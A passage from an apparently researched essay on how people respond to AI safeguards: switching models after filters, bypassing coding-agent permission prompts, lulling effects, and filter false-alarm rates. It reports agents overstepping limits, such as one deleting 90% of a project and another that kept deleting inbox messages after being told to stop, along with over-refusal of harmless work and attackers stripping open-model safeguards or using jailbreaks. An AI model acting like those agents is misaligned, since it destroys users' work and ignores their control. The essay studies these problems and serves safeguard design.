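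Some people who appear to switch may already have been using other models. Suppose 100 people complain about a new filter, and 40 of them use an open-weight model the following month. If 35 of the 100 were using one before the change, the net increase is only five. Security researchers and AI enthusiasts are especially likely to have used several models all along, and they are also the most likely to write about switching.

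A browsing panel like Comscore's could help distinguish these possibilities. Researchers could compare people who often write fiction with Gemini with people who rarely run into its filters, and see whether the first group began to visit other chatbots more after the change. This would detect moves to other websites, but not to models that people run on their own computers.

### What do malicious users lose by switching?

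Legitimate users who switch mostly lose time, though those without Hugging Face's resources may lose a lot of it. Malicious users may find it just as easy to switch, but the safeguard can still reduce harm if the alternative is worse at helping them.

In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, security researcher Saxe (2026) doubts that safeguards on closed models hinder attackers much. Saxe argues that attackers are unlikely to rely heavily on products whose staff monitor and block them. Open-weight models are only a few months behind closed ones, and attackers can remove their safeguards and train them further for attacks. Restrictions on closed models would therefore mainly hold back defenders.

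Official evidence partly supports the idea that restricted users move to AI products with fewer safeguards. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency attributed the attackers' lower costs largely to hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". So attackers do use open models, but this doesn't show that they switched because of safeguards. They may never have used a closed model, or may have chosen an open one because it was cheap.

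The existence of illegal resellers suggests that Saxe's argument goes too far. They sell unauthorised access to models, presumably including closed ones, since anyone can download an open model legally. If some attackers pay for access to closed models, they probably think these are better than the free alternatives, or at least more convenient.

How much an attacker loses by switching depends on the task. Lawfare describes an independent evaluation that compared Kimi 2.5, a Chinese open-weight model released in January 2026, with leading closed models released about two months earlier. Kimi 2.5 was competitive on structured security tasks but not as good at finding and exploiting new flaws. Suppose a safeguard drives every attacker to an open model that finds 70 flaws for every 100 the closed one would have found. Attackers would then find 30% fewer flaws, even though the safeguard stopped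 none of them. Defenders who have to switch would also find 30% fewer, which is the strongest reason to let them use the better model.

This advantage is temporary for any one model. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) put the gap between open and closed models at less than a year and said it had been shrinking. A safeguard on a new closed model may therefore delay attackers by some months, until an open model can do the same work. The delay could still be useful if defenders use it to find and fix flaws first.

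For many attacks, however, the weaker model is good enough. The NCSC noted that attackers were exploiting no new weaknesses in autumn 2026, and that ordinary good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. An attacker who only needs to find a forgotten password or an unprotected server loses very little by switching to a weaker model.

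## Do people switch off the permission prompts of AI agents?

Many users of coding agents switch off some or all of the permission prompts, and they approve nearly all of the rest. In a large experiment commissioned by Anthropic, people stopped only about one in seven planted dangerous commands. This is probably mostly because there are so many prompts and they contain so little information. Some users also relax because they have other protection, or watch the agent instead of approving each step.

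### What a prompt asks

A coding agent works in a loop. The model proposes an action, such as editing a file or running a command, and the software around it carries out the action and returns the result to the model. A permission prompt interrupts this loop, and the user can usually approve the action, refuse it, or tell the agent not to ask about similar actions again.

When Anthropic published *Auto mode for Claude Code* in March 2026, its coding agent required the user's approval by default for every file change and every shell command (a text instruction to the computer). A single task can involve hundreds of these actions, because the agent searches the files, edits some of them, runs the tests, reads the errors and tries again. Approving 200 prompts at ten seconds each would take 33 minutes. The user also cannot start a large task and walk away, which is much of the attraction of an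 agent.

Prompts are also hard to judge. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, give the example of a command that runs a setup script. The command looks routine, but a user who approves it authorises whatever code the script contains. A command to build a project looks harmless even if a malicious component will use the build to read the user's passwords. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of such systems, concludes that most prompts in commercial products show a bare one-line command, and that previews of file changes and summaries of plans are much more informative.

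Michael and Roesner (2026) examined five commercial agents in *How Agents Ask for Permission* and found that users who are tired of frequent prompts can often only switch to an automatic reviewer that they can't see into or control much.

### How often users approve

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts. By then, 25% of interactive sessions started with the permission checks bypassed, and 62% of users had at some point either bypassed the checks or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands. About half of command-line users had also written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules covered a whole programming language, such as Python, which in practice lets the agent run almost anything.

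The 62% includes anyone who once clicked "don't ask again" on a harmless command, so it overstates how many people have given up on prompts. The 25% is a better measure, although it leaves out people who switch the checks off later in a session.

A 97% approval rate is consistent with careful review. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them. Anthropic's stronger evidence is that users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval, so they evidently read some of what they are asked to approve. But a plan describes the work in ordinary language before it starts, and people probably reject many plans because they want the work done differently, not because the plan is dangerous. To measure how many dangerous commands users approve, researchers would have to plant some among the prompts.

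### The experiment with planted commands

Anthropic recruited 1,053 paid testers through a research company to work in a test environment. They knew that they were in a coding study and that someone was evaluating them, but not what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

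The testers stopped the dangerous command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions, or 13.6%. Anthropic found that an automated check stopped 89% of the same commands. The testers stopped only six of the 116 commands that the check let through.

Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. This looks like approval fatigue, in which people approve prompts by habit after seeing many. But Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the timing of the dangerous commands at random. If it didn't, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

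Fatigue within a session also can't explain most of the failures, because testers missed 83% of the dangerous commands even early on. They may have brought the habit of clicking "yes" from their own work, or not have understood the commands. They may also not have cared much, since the projects weren't theirs and they had no files to lose. People would probably stop more dangerous commands on their own computers, but we can't tell from the experiment how many more.

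Anthropic published these results to justify making the automated check the default, and it chose what to test and what to report, though that doesn't make the results wrong. Commenting on the announcement in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the independent developer Willison (2026) accepted that "confirmation fatigue is real" and that the check is better than constant approvals, but pointed out that it would still miss 11% of the dangerous commands. Willison also wanted more independent confirmation of the related claim that the check protects against malicious instructions hidden in what the agent reads.

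Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions where users approved actions by hand, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. These users had their own work to lose, so one objection to the experiment doesn't apply here. But they weren't randomly assigned to manual or automated approval, and flagged sessions can't show how often prompts fail in ordinary use.

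### Can people do better?

People stopped far more unwanted actions in a smaller experiment with simpler prompts. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked people who didn't work in software to supervise a simulated assistant for a day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant attempted 18 actions, and seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. The 34 people who had to approve or block each action blocked about 60% of these seven.

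Most of their mistakes were also less worrying than approving a dangerous command. For example, 30 of the 34 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. If that action is excluded, they blocked 68%.

The prompts described each action in plain language, including the amount of money or the recipient, and there were only 18 of them. But unwanted actions were much more common than in Anthropic's experiment. Seven of the 18 requests were questionable, so participants had more reason to keep reading than a tester who had seen dozens of harmless commands. Participants had also just answered questions about what they would want an assistant to do without asking. The comparison suggests that people can review an agent's actions when the prompts are few and readable, but it doesn't prove that clearer wording would fix the prompts of coding agents.

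### When a stricter safeguard protects less

The earlier formula for people who escape a safeguard simplifies if dangerous actions are equally common and equally harmful in all sessions. If a share k of sessions keep the safeguard, and it stops a share d of the dangerous actions in them, it stops a share k × d of all dangerous actions.

The figures in this table are invented for illustration. The mild prompt takes one click, while the strict one requires the user to type a sentence about what the command will do.

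| Safeguard | Sessions that keep it (k) | Dangerous actions stopped in those sessions (d) | Stopped overall (k × d) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mild prompt | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| Strict prompt | 30% | 45% | 13.5% |

The strict prompt works more than twice as well as the mild one for people who keep it on, but it protects less overall because so many people switch it off. It would have to stay on in about 36% of sessions to match the mild prompt. A company that measured only how well each prompt works while it is on (d), using testers who couldn't switch anything off, would wrongly choose the strict one.

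Anthropic's figures allow a rough estimate for real prompts. If users keep the prompts on in 75% of sessions and stop 13.6% of the dangerous commands in those sessions, the prompts stop about 10% of all dangerous commands. This estimate is also illustrative, because the two numbers come from different people. The true figure could be lower if users tend to bypass the prompts for their riskiest work. For example, if the quarter of sessions without prompts contained half of the dangerous commands, the prompts would stop only about 7%.

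Strictness doesn't have to reduce protection, though. A safeguard that stopped 89% of dangerous commands would match the 10% even if people kept it on in only 12% of sessions. How much users dislike a safeguard matters most when the alternatives stop similar shares of dangerous commands.

### Reports of damaged and leaked files

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. In 158 of them, someone suffered actual harm, such as a wiped drive or a leaked password. The others described possible attacks or weaknesses. Automatic approval contributed to 80 of the 290 cases, and uninformative prompts to 31.

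One user of the coding agent Cursor turned off its delete protection so that the agent could clear up duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project.

We can't tell from these reports how much more dangerous it is to work without prompts. Automatic approval was involved in 28% of them, and 25% of Claude Code sessions start with the checks bypassed. The closeness of these figures isn't good evidence that working without prompts adds little risk, because the reports cover 13 products over two years and include weaknesses that hadn't harmed anyone. As with police reports on seat belts, we would also need to know about the sessions in which nothing went wrong.

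The reports are better evidence of how bad the damage can be. Users couldn't fully recover their files or data in 40% of the cases where the outcome was known. The 31 cases with uninformative prompts also show that leaving prompts on isn't enough if users can't tell what they are approving.

### Do experienced users supervise differently?

People who switch off prompts may still supervise the agent in another way. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

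Anthropic interprets this as a change in strategy, from approving each step to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but some of the rise in interruptions could occur without users paying more attention, because those who have switched prompts off can no longer stop the agent by refusing one and have to interrupt it instead. Even experienced users leave the agent alone in more than 90% of turns, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

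The trend may also partly reflect who keeps using the product. People who reach 750 sessions probably liked working with an agent from the start, and may have been more willing to trust it. Some of the increase could also come from people gradually finding the setting they already wanted, since the default was to ask about everything.

Interrupting an agent is a poor substitute for a prompt when a single command could do the damage, because the command may finish before anyone reacts. Yan mentions a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to. Most interruptions have little to do with danger. In Anthropic's data, the most common reasons were that the agent needed missing information or correction (32%) and that it was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%).

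Developers gave similar reasons for intervening in a survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026). Of 203 developers, 65% said they intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task, and 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Watching the agent therefore seems good for catching work heading in the wrong direction, but less reliable for preventing sudden damage.

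### Fatigue, compensation or sensible supervision?

If fatigue is the problem, people should become less careful as they see more prompts, even when they are no better protected. That fits the decline in Anthropic's experiment and what software practitioners say about themselves. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. A third of the 107 said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but stopped caring after seeing many similar requests. Another complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of working faster.

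Of the practitioners, 47.7% said they read prompts carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved them by default. 76.6% said they checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more closely. If these answers are accurate, they should do much better than Anthropic's testers, who missed most of the clearly dangerous commands. People may be more careful with their own files. But the answers are self-reported, and few people like to admit that they don't read what they approve.

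General carelessness is a less likely explanation. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 64% of developers often approved at least one kind of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the figure was still 61%. These developers take care over code that they can read at their own pace after the work is done, but not over commands that interrupt them while they are doing something else. This roughly fits the compliance budget, since prompts use up effort hundreds of times a day.

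Ignorance of the risks doesn't seem to be the main cause either. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Knowing about incidents presumably doesn't make people careless. Some may have learned of the risks from their own mistakes, and others may work in teams that give agents more freedom.

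Switching off prompts is circumvention rather than risk compensation. Risk compensation better describes how some practitioners behave when the agent works in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits which files it can reach. Several practitioners interviewed by Salerno and colleagues paid less attention to prompts in a sandbox, and 82% of those surveyed said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment.

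Most of this relaxation is probably justified, because a sandbox limits the damage. But Zhong and colleagues found cases of agents deleting project files inside a sandbox or leaking passwords accessible from inside it. Someone who stops reading prompts because of the sandbox would lose some of its benefit. Salerno and colleagues asked only what people were more likely to do, so their survey can't show how large the offset is.

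Yan's experiment may contain another case of compensation. Before the simulated day began, 35 people set rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money. For each kind, they chose whether the assistant could act without asking, had to ask first or could not act at all. They then blocked about 40% of the unwanted actions, compared with 60% among people who set no rules and were asked to approve each action. The rule-setters had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and they mostly said yes when the assistant asked.

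Fatigue can't easily explain this, because the people who set rules got an average of 11 prompts and the other group got 18. Perhaps setting the rules made them feel that they had already dealt with the danger. If so, one would expect them to feel more in control than the other group, but they didn't report feeling reliably more in control. The experiment was also small, and Yan designed it to compare whole permission systems, not to find out why people approve.

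Skipping prompts can also be reasonable. Suppose that one command in 10,000 would destroy eight hours of work, and that a careful user would catch it every time. Reading a prompt then saves about three seconds on average, so if reading it takes ten seconds, the user is better off skipping it. If the command would instead destroy a company database that takes 1,000 hours to rebuild, reading each prompt saves six minutes on average, which is well worth ten seconds. Sensible users would therefore ignore prompts about files they can easily restore and read those about anything important, especially if other people would bear the loss.

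By their own account, practitioners partly follow this pattern. They report checking risky requests more closely, and more than half said they would never give an agent full administrative access or let it see sensitive data. Many also supervise in other ways, with 69% interrupting or redirecting the agent when necessary and 52% checking the result once it has finished.

However, Wu and colleagues found no sign that developers who gave agents more autonomy made up for it with other safeguards. None of 110 comparisons linked greater autonomy to more use of any safeguard. In most comparisons of autonomy with approval habits, developers who gave agents more autonomy in some part of their work also approved actions without close review more often. The researchers didn't test whether these developers watched their agents more closely, so the developers may have relied on interrupting the agents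 instead.

The survey included 65 developers who work on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm. For six of the seven kinds of action, they reported giving approval without close review more often than the other developers did, even though they should have the most reason to read prompts. They may have better protection elsewhere, such as a second person who checks every change. If they don't, fatigue or habit is a more likely explanation than a reasonable change in supervision.

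## Do safeguards make users trust AI too much?

Refusals don't seem to make people trust a chatbot's other answers more. In an experiment with 599 people, some used a chatbot that sometimes refused to answer and others used one that never refused. The first group didn't rate their chatbot's answers as more accurate than the second group did. But the refusals had nothing to do with danger, and some safeguards outside AI have made people less careful about things the safeguard didn't cover.

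Trusting AI too much is the response to safeguards that most closely matches what Peltzman described, because the user feels protected rather than obstructed. Such a user might check fewer of a chatbot's answers, tell it more secrets or give an agent bigger tasks.

### Child-resistant caps

From 1972, American rules required child-resistant caps on aspirin and some other drugs. In *Consumer Behavior and the Safety Effects of Product Safety Regulation* (1985), the economist Kip Viscusi found no fall in child poisonings from the products with these caps, and a rise in poisonings from related products without them. He attributed this to a "lulling effect", in which people become less vigilant because they believe a safeguard covers more than it does.

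Parents could have undone the benefit of safety caps in two ways. Some left the caps off because they were hard to open, which is circumvention. Others may have left closed bottles within reach because they believed the caps were childproof, which is lulling. The rise in poisonings from products sold without safety caps is the better evidence for lulling, since difficulty opening the aspirin wouldn't explain carelessness with other bottles. But poisonings from painkillers without the caps could also have risen simply because families bought more of them. Viscusi conceded that the figures couldn't separate the effect of the caps from other changes in behaviour during the 1970s.

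Other researchers found that the caps worked. *Effect of Safety Packaging on Aspirin Ingestion by Children* compares ingestions before the rule with those two to three years later, and estimates that the caps cut ingestions of baby aspirin by 45 to 55% and of other aspirin by 40 to 45%. Some of that drop could reflect a decline that had already begun. If ingestions had been falling by 10% a year, they would have dropped by 27% in three years without any caps. An earlier decline could also explain some of the fall in young children's deaths from aspirin and its substitutes, from 58 in 1970 to 18 in 1978, according to the American public health agency CDC.

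The evidence on deaths is stronger where researchers allowed for such trends. In *Child Resistant Packaging Saves Lives*, staff at the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which administers the rules, estimated that the caps on aspirin and prescription drugs had saved about 700 children, after adjusting for the general fall in accidental child deaths and for changes in how much medicine people used. A separate study by the CPSC's Gregory Rodgers, reported in the Los Angeles Times article *Child-Resistant Packaging a Proven Lifesaver* (1996), put the fall in children's deaths from prescription drugs at 45%. The agency was judging its own rules, but adjusting for trends answers the main objection to the simpler comparisons.

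Viscusi counted poisonings and the agency counted deaths, so both could be partly right. A cap that only slows a child down might not prevent a poisoning, but the child may swallow fewer pills before an adult notices.

More recent cases suggest that convenience is often to blame. In *Circumstances Involved in Unsupervised Solid Dose Medication Exposures Among Young Children*, Agarwal, Lovegrove and colleagues analysed 4,496 calls to American poison centres in 2017. In 51.5% of the cases involving prescription drugs, the pills were out of their original packaging when the child found them. People had often moved them to a pill organiser or a plastic bag to help them remember to take them or to travel with them. However, the researchers asked for reasons only when the pills weren't in their closed original container, so they would have missed a grandparent who left a closed bottle by the bed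 because they trusted the cap.

Viscusi later found a much smaller effect for child-resistant cigarette lighters, which Viscusi and Cavallo (1994) tested with 200 people in *The Effect of Product Safety Regulation on Safety Precautions*. The design made people think the lighters were safer, but there was no clear sign that they overestimated the improvement. Viscusi and Cavallo then used the relationship between how dangerous people thought lighters were and the precautions they took to estimate how much less careful they would become. They concluded that the design would prevent far more injuries than the lost caution would cause. The study estimated how people would behave and did not count fires, but it shows that people can feel safer because of a safeguard and still keep most of its benefit.

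### Why spillover matters

Lulling does the most damage when people relax about dangers that the safeguard doesn't cover. Suppose that a safeguard removes a share s of the harm from the dangers it covers, that these dangers account for a share a of all the harm, and that people respond by taking a share b more risk with everything. The remaining harm is

(1 + b)(1 − as).

If a safeguard halves the harm from the dangers it covers, but those dangers cause only a fifth of all harm, it reduces total harm by 10%. People would cancel that benefit by taking 11% more risk, whereas they would have to take 100% more if the safeguard covered every danger.

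Many chatbot safeguards cover only a small part of what can go wrong. A filter that blocks instructions for making weapons doesn't catch wrong tax advice. If users took the filter as a sign that the company had checked everything, even a small drop in their vigilance could harm them more than the filter helps them.

### Privacy controls

People sometimes reveal more when they have more control over their information, even if the control doesn't protect them. In *Misplaced Confidences*, Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein (2010) ran three online survey experiments with students at a North American university. They varied the students' control over whether their answers would be published, but not over who could see the answers or how they were used.

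In one experiment, researchers told some students that a profile containing their answers would appear on a new university networking site. They told others that they would publish only half of the profiles, chosen at random. The second group ran half the risk of exposure but revealed less. These students seem to have reacted more to losing control over publication than to the lower odds of it. The lottery may also have struck them as odd and made them suspicious.

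Brandimarte and colleagues argue that technologies designed to protect privacy can leave people more exposed if the extra control makes them reveal enough. Chatbots could have the same problem. A user who switches off "use my chats for training" may feel free to describe a medical condition in detail, although the company might still store the conversation.

Mentioning privacy can also make people more guarded. Acquisti's lecture slides, *Privacy Behavioral Economics and the Illusion of Control* (2010), summarise earlier experiments in which people revealed less when assured of confidentiality, and were more likely to give sensitive information to unprofessional websites than to professional ones. An assurance may remind people of a risk without giving them a way to act on it, as a control does. So a safety notice on a chatbot could easily make users more cautious rather than less.

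### Warning labels

Warning labels on some false news stories can make people more likely to believe false stories without one. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues called this the "implied truth effect" in a 2020 paper of that name. In their first experiment, with 5,271 people, warnings made false headlines seem somewhat less accurate. But people who saw warnings on some headlines judged the rest to be more accurate than people who saw no warnings did.

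In the second experiment, 1,568 people said which headlines they would consider sharing. When no headlines had labels, they would consider sharing 29.8% of the false ones. When some false headlines had labels, they would consider sharing 16.1% of those, but 36.2% of the false headlines without labels. If these rates held however many headlines had labels, fact-checkers would need to label about 32% of false headlines before the labels reduced overall sharing of false headlines. The increase in sharing of false headlines without labels would probably be smaller if labels were rare, because people would have less reason to think that anyone had checked the rest.

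This kind of trust is partly reasonable. Suppose half of 100 headlines are false and fact-checkers label 20 of the false ones. Of the 80 that remain, 50 are true, so an unlabelled headline has a 62.5% chance of being true, up from 50%. People go wrong when they assume fact-checkers have checked every headline. When the researchers also labelled some true headlines as true, which made it clearer that the others hadn't been checked, the effect disappeared and even slightly reversed.

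A chatbot's refusals could work like these labels. If it declines questions that it can't answer well, users may infer that the answers it does give are reliable.

### Do refusals make other answers seem more accurate?

Nahar and colleagues tested this inference in an experiment published in September 2026. They recruited 599 American adults, most of whom used AI tools at least a few times a week, and showed each of them 18 questions on subjects such as health, law and finance. The answers appeared on screen as if a chatbot were typing them, but the researchers had prepared them all in advance with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some answers were true, some were false but plausible, and some were refusals.

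The study compared five groups. In one group, the chatbot never refused to answer, and gave nine true and nine false answers. It refused twice in two of the groups and four times in the other two, and half of its remaining answers were true and half false. In one group of each pair, the chatbot said only that it was unable to answer, while in the other it added that it had found too little information or conflicting information. The table shows the average ratings on a scale from 1 to 5.

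| Condition | Accuracy of true answers | Accuracy of false answers | Satisfaction with true answers | Satisfaction with false answers | Satisfaction with refusals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No refusals | 3.98 | 3.06 | 3.78 | 2.97 | – |
| Two refusals, unexplained | 3.86 | 3.06 | 3.75 | 2.98 | 1.23 |
| Two refusals, explained | 3.89 | 3.05 | 3.77 | 2.99 | 1.91 |
| Four refusals, unexplained | 3.92 | 3.11 | 3.75 | 3.03 | 1.24 |
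| Four refusals, explained | 3.91 | 3.16 | 3.78 | 3.09 | 1.41 |

The false answers seemed hardly more accurate to people in the lower four rows than in the first, and none of the differences between conditions in perceived accuracy was statistically significant. If refusals made people less wary, the false answers should have seemed more accurate in those four rows. Refusals also didn't improve people's overall opinion of the chatbot, measured on questions that included how trustworthy and reliable it seemed.

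The results don't rule out a small effect. People who saw four explained refusals rated false answers 0.10 points more accurate than people who saw none. The margin of error allows a true difference of up to about 0.28, which is a third of the average gap between ratings of true and false answers. People also rated a chatbot that sometimes refused as more confident in its false answers, by 3.6 points out of 100, though this could be chance.

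The random order of the questions may have hidden part of any effect, because a refusal can't affect ratings that people have already given. People in the groups with two refusals saw on average about a third of their answers before the first refusal, and those with four refusals saw a fifth.

People were much more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, even though they could tell the false answers were less accurate than the true ones. Explaining a refusal raised satisfaction with it by 0.68 points when there were two refusals, but by only 0.18 points when there were four, an effect not distinguishable from zero. People who got two explained refusals were still slightly less satisfied across all 18 replies than people who got none (3.21 against 3.38). A company that adjusted its chatbot to please users could therefore end up with one that guesses instead of refusing.

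People who dislike uncertainty could be especially vulnerable, since they saw less difference between true and false answers and preferred the chatbot that never refused. Nahar and colleagues sensibly warn against making a chatbot answer more readily just to suit these users.

### Would refusals over danger be different?

In this experiment, the chatbot either gave no reason for refusing or said that it lacked good information. Refusing for lack of information should have been more likely to lull users into trusting its other answers than refusing on safety grounds. A chatbot that admits ignorance seems to be applying a standard of accuracy, and people might expect its other answers to meet that standard. Users can't judge how well a chatbot knows history from its refusal to explain how to pick a lock.

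On the other hand, if an AI refuses a request because it is dangerous, users might think the company is careful in general. They could then assume that it would have blocked any bad medical advice, much as parents may have assumed that a capped bottle was safe anywhere. Nahar and colleagues left out polarising topics and didn't include such refusals, so their experiment can't show whether this happens.

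They also measured people's opinions rather than their behavior. Being asked to rate an answer's accuracy encourages people to think about it, which a busy user might not do. The participants couldn't look anything up or ask a follow-up question, and they lost nothing by believing a false answer. Drivers could feel anti-lock brakes working and learn what the brakes let them do, but these participants had about 17 minutes with a chatbot and no way to find out how far they could rely on it.

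A closer test would be to tell a random half of a chatbot's users that it had passed a strict safety review, give everyone the same mixture of good and bad answers, and count how many bad answers each group acted on. Both groups would have to use the same chatbot, because a reviewed one might really be safer, and its users might then be right to check less.

### When users question an answer

Chat logs show what people do without a researcher prompting them. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) analysed 489,283 chatbot replies, each paired with the user's next message. The pairs came from WildChat, which Kireyev also used, and from conversations people had shared publicly. In 368,644 of them, the user was responding to a checkable claim or recommendation.

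The researchers used an AI model to sort these responses. Users "checked" an answer if they asked for a source or wrote something like "Are you sure?", and "challenged" it if they said it was wrong or offered a correction. Otherwise the model counted them as accepting it. Users checked or challenged an answer 28.7% of the time.

Users checked or challenged the AI more often after a reply that included a refusal. After adjusting for factors such as topic and reply length, the ratio of users who checked to users who accepted was 1.83 times as high as after other replies, and the ratio for challenging was 2.09 times as high. For example, if 10 users checked for every 70 who accepted after other replies, about 18 would check for every 70 who accepted after a refusal. When users were looking for information, the ratio for challenging was 2.93 times as high.

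The users were probably arguing with the refusal itself, so this is weak evidence against lulling. Lulling would show up later, when the chatbot gives a full answer and the user doesn't challenge it. Biswas and Lin didn't compare the answers that followed a refusal with other answers. The sample is also narrow. It contains only 2,159 replies with refusals, and most of these must have included some advice or information, because a bare refusal contains no claim to check.

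Users who question one answer don't seem to stay suspicious for long. They were 25.5 percentage points more likely to question the next answer, but mostly because some conversations were argumentative throughout. When Biswas and Lin compared exchanges within the same conversation, their estimates ranged from 2.9 points less likely to 7.6 points more likely, depending on the method and conversation length. If questioning one answer has so little effect on how closely people read the next, a single refusal may not have much effect either, whether it reassures or annoys them.

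Users were somewhat more likely to check or challenge replies that included a disclaimer or a suggestion to verify something, and a little more likely to do so when the chatbot expressed uncertainty. The warnings may not have caused this, because chatbots probably add them to answers that people would question anyway. Still, if disclaimers made users much less careful, we would expect users to check or challenge these replies less often.

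References to outside authority are a more likely source of false security. About 32% of the replies seemed to mention research, experts or reports, though a small check suggested the true figure was nearer 21%. Only 1.3% included a web address, so most users who wanted to check the evidence had no link to follow. Users questioned replies that cited an authority more often than they questioned other replies, so the references didn't simply discourage questions.

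The 28.7% is not an estimate of how often people verify what a chatbot tells them. In the logs, someone who looked up an answer elsewhere and found it correct would count as accepting it, just like someone who never thought about it. Users who stopped replying aren't in the data.

### Does cheap undo make agents careless?

With AI agents, the worry is that people will delegate too much because they can reverse the agent's mistakes. In *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, Bhatia and Neuman (2026) apply this worry mainly to developers. An agent has to decide whether it is sure enough of the user's wishes to act without asking. If a mistake would do serious harm, the developer will make the agent ask often. If the software can cancel a payment or restore a file automatically, the developer may let the agent guess more, partly because users find constant questions tiring.

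Suppose a question takes the user 10 seconds to answer and a mistake takes 10 minutes to repair. The agent should ask whenever its chance of being wrong is above 1.7%. If an undo button cuts the repair to 30 seconds, the agent should ask only when the chance is above 33%. It will make many more mistakes, but the user will still save time overall.

The same standard causes trouble if the agent applies it to an action that nobody can undo. Bhatia and Neuman describe an agent that pays a holding deposit on a flat, after which the letting agency's own agent demands the tenant's full bank history and biometric ID. A security system stops the transaction, and the tenant loses the deposit. If the deposit were $300 and the chance of such a failure were one in four, going ahead without asking would save the tenant a 10-second question but carry an expected loss of $75. The undo feature would have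 made the agent careless about an action it didn't cover, just as Viscusi thought the caps had made people careless with other medicines.

Bhatia and Neuman call this moral hazard, which means taking more risk because someone else will bear the losses. They present it as a hypothesis and say that nobody has measured it in working systems. It is plausible, but a developer who runs the agent also pays for much of the wasted computing and may lose customers whose deposits disappear. The closest evidence in the surveys of coding agents is about users, not developers. Practitioners said they would grant permission more readily in an isolated environment. Experienced users also approve more actions automatically, but that may be because they have got to know the agent.

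Bhatia and Neuman suggest keeping developers careful by counting every mistake that is undone permanently against the agent's reputation, just as airlines record near misses even when nobody gets hurt. But near-miss reporting depends on people being willing to report. If each undo damaged an agent's reputation, its developer would have a reason to make the agent leave small mistakes in place.

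## How should AI safeguards be designed if users may resist them?

Developers should start by refusing fewer harmless requests, since these refusals give people with legitimate work a reason to get round the safeguard or stop using the product. They should also usually tell users when a safeguard has acted, and interrupt them only about things that matter. To prevent rare, catastrophic misuse, developers can reasonably accept annoying users far more. The evidence for this advice is uneven, because much of it comes from AI companies' tests of their own products, which seldom track what users do next.

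### Fewer false alarms

Suppose a chatbot gets 100,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. Its filter catches 95 of the harmful ones and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. That sounds accurate, but 1% of 99,900 is 999, so 91% of the blocked requests are harmless. In general, if a share p of requests is harmful, and the filter blocks a share d of the harmful requests and a share f of the harmless ones, the share of blocks that are false alarms is

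f(1 − p) / [f(1 − p) + dp].

The table shows this share for a filter that catches 95% of harmful requests.

| Harmful requests | False alarms, if the filter blocks 1% of harmless requests | False alarms, if it blocks 0.1% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 51% | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 91% | 51% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 91% |

The rarer misuse is, the larger the share of refusals that affect innocent people. If users learn that most refusals are mistakes, they have good reason to try again.

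Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, uses separate filters to detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. When a filter flags a request in Anthropic's apps, a weaker model answers instead and the user gets a notice. At launch, Anthropic said that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions and that the filters would sometimes flag harmless requests.

Some legitimate work triggered the safety filters much more often. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts at a public set of coding tasks hit a safety refusal. None of the tasks involved an attack, though some may have looked like hacking. Fable 5 still scored 84.3%, compared with 88% for Mythos 5, the same model without those filters, because a weaker fallback model finished the blocked tasks. A good fallback can therefore make each false alarm much less disruptive.

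Anthropic causes some of these false alarms on purpose. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that the filters block even though they are probably harmless. Many jailbreaks get only slightly past a filter, so a wide margin keeps them from reaching anything dangerous. Narrowing the margin would please users but make small jailbreaks more dangerous. After Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws, the company added a filter that stopped the technique in over 99% of cases but flagged harmless coding more often.

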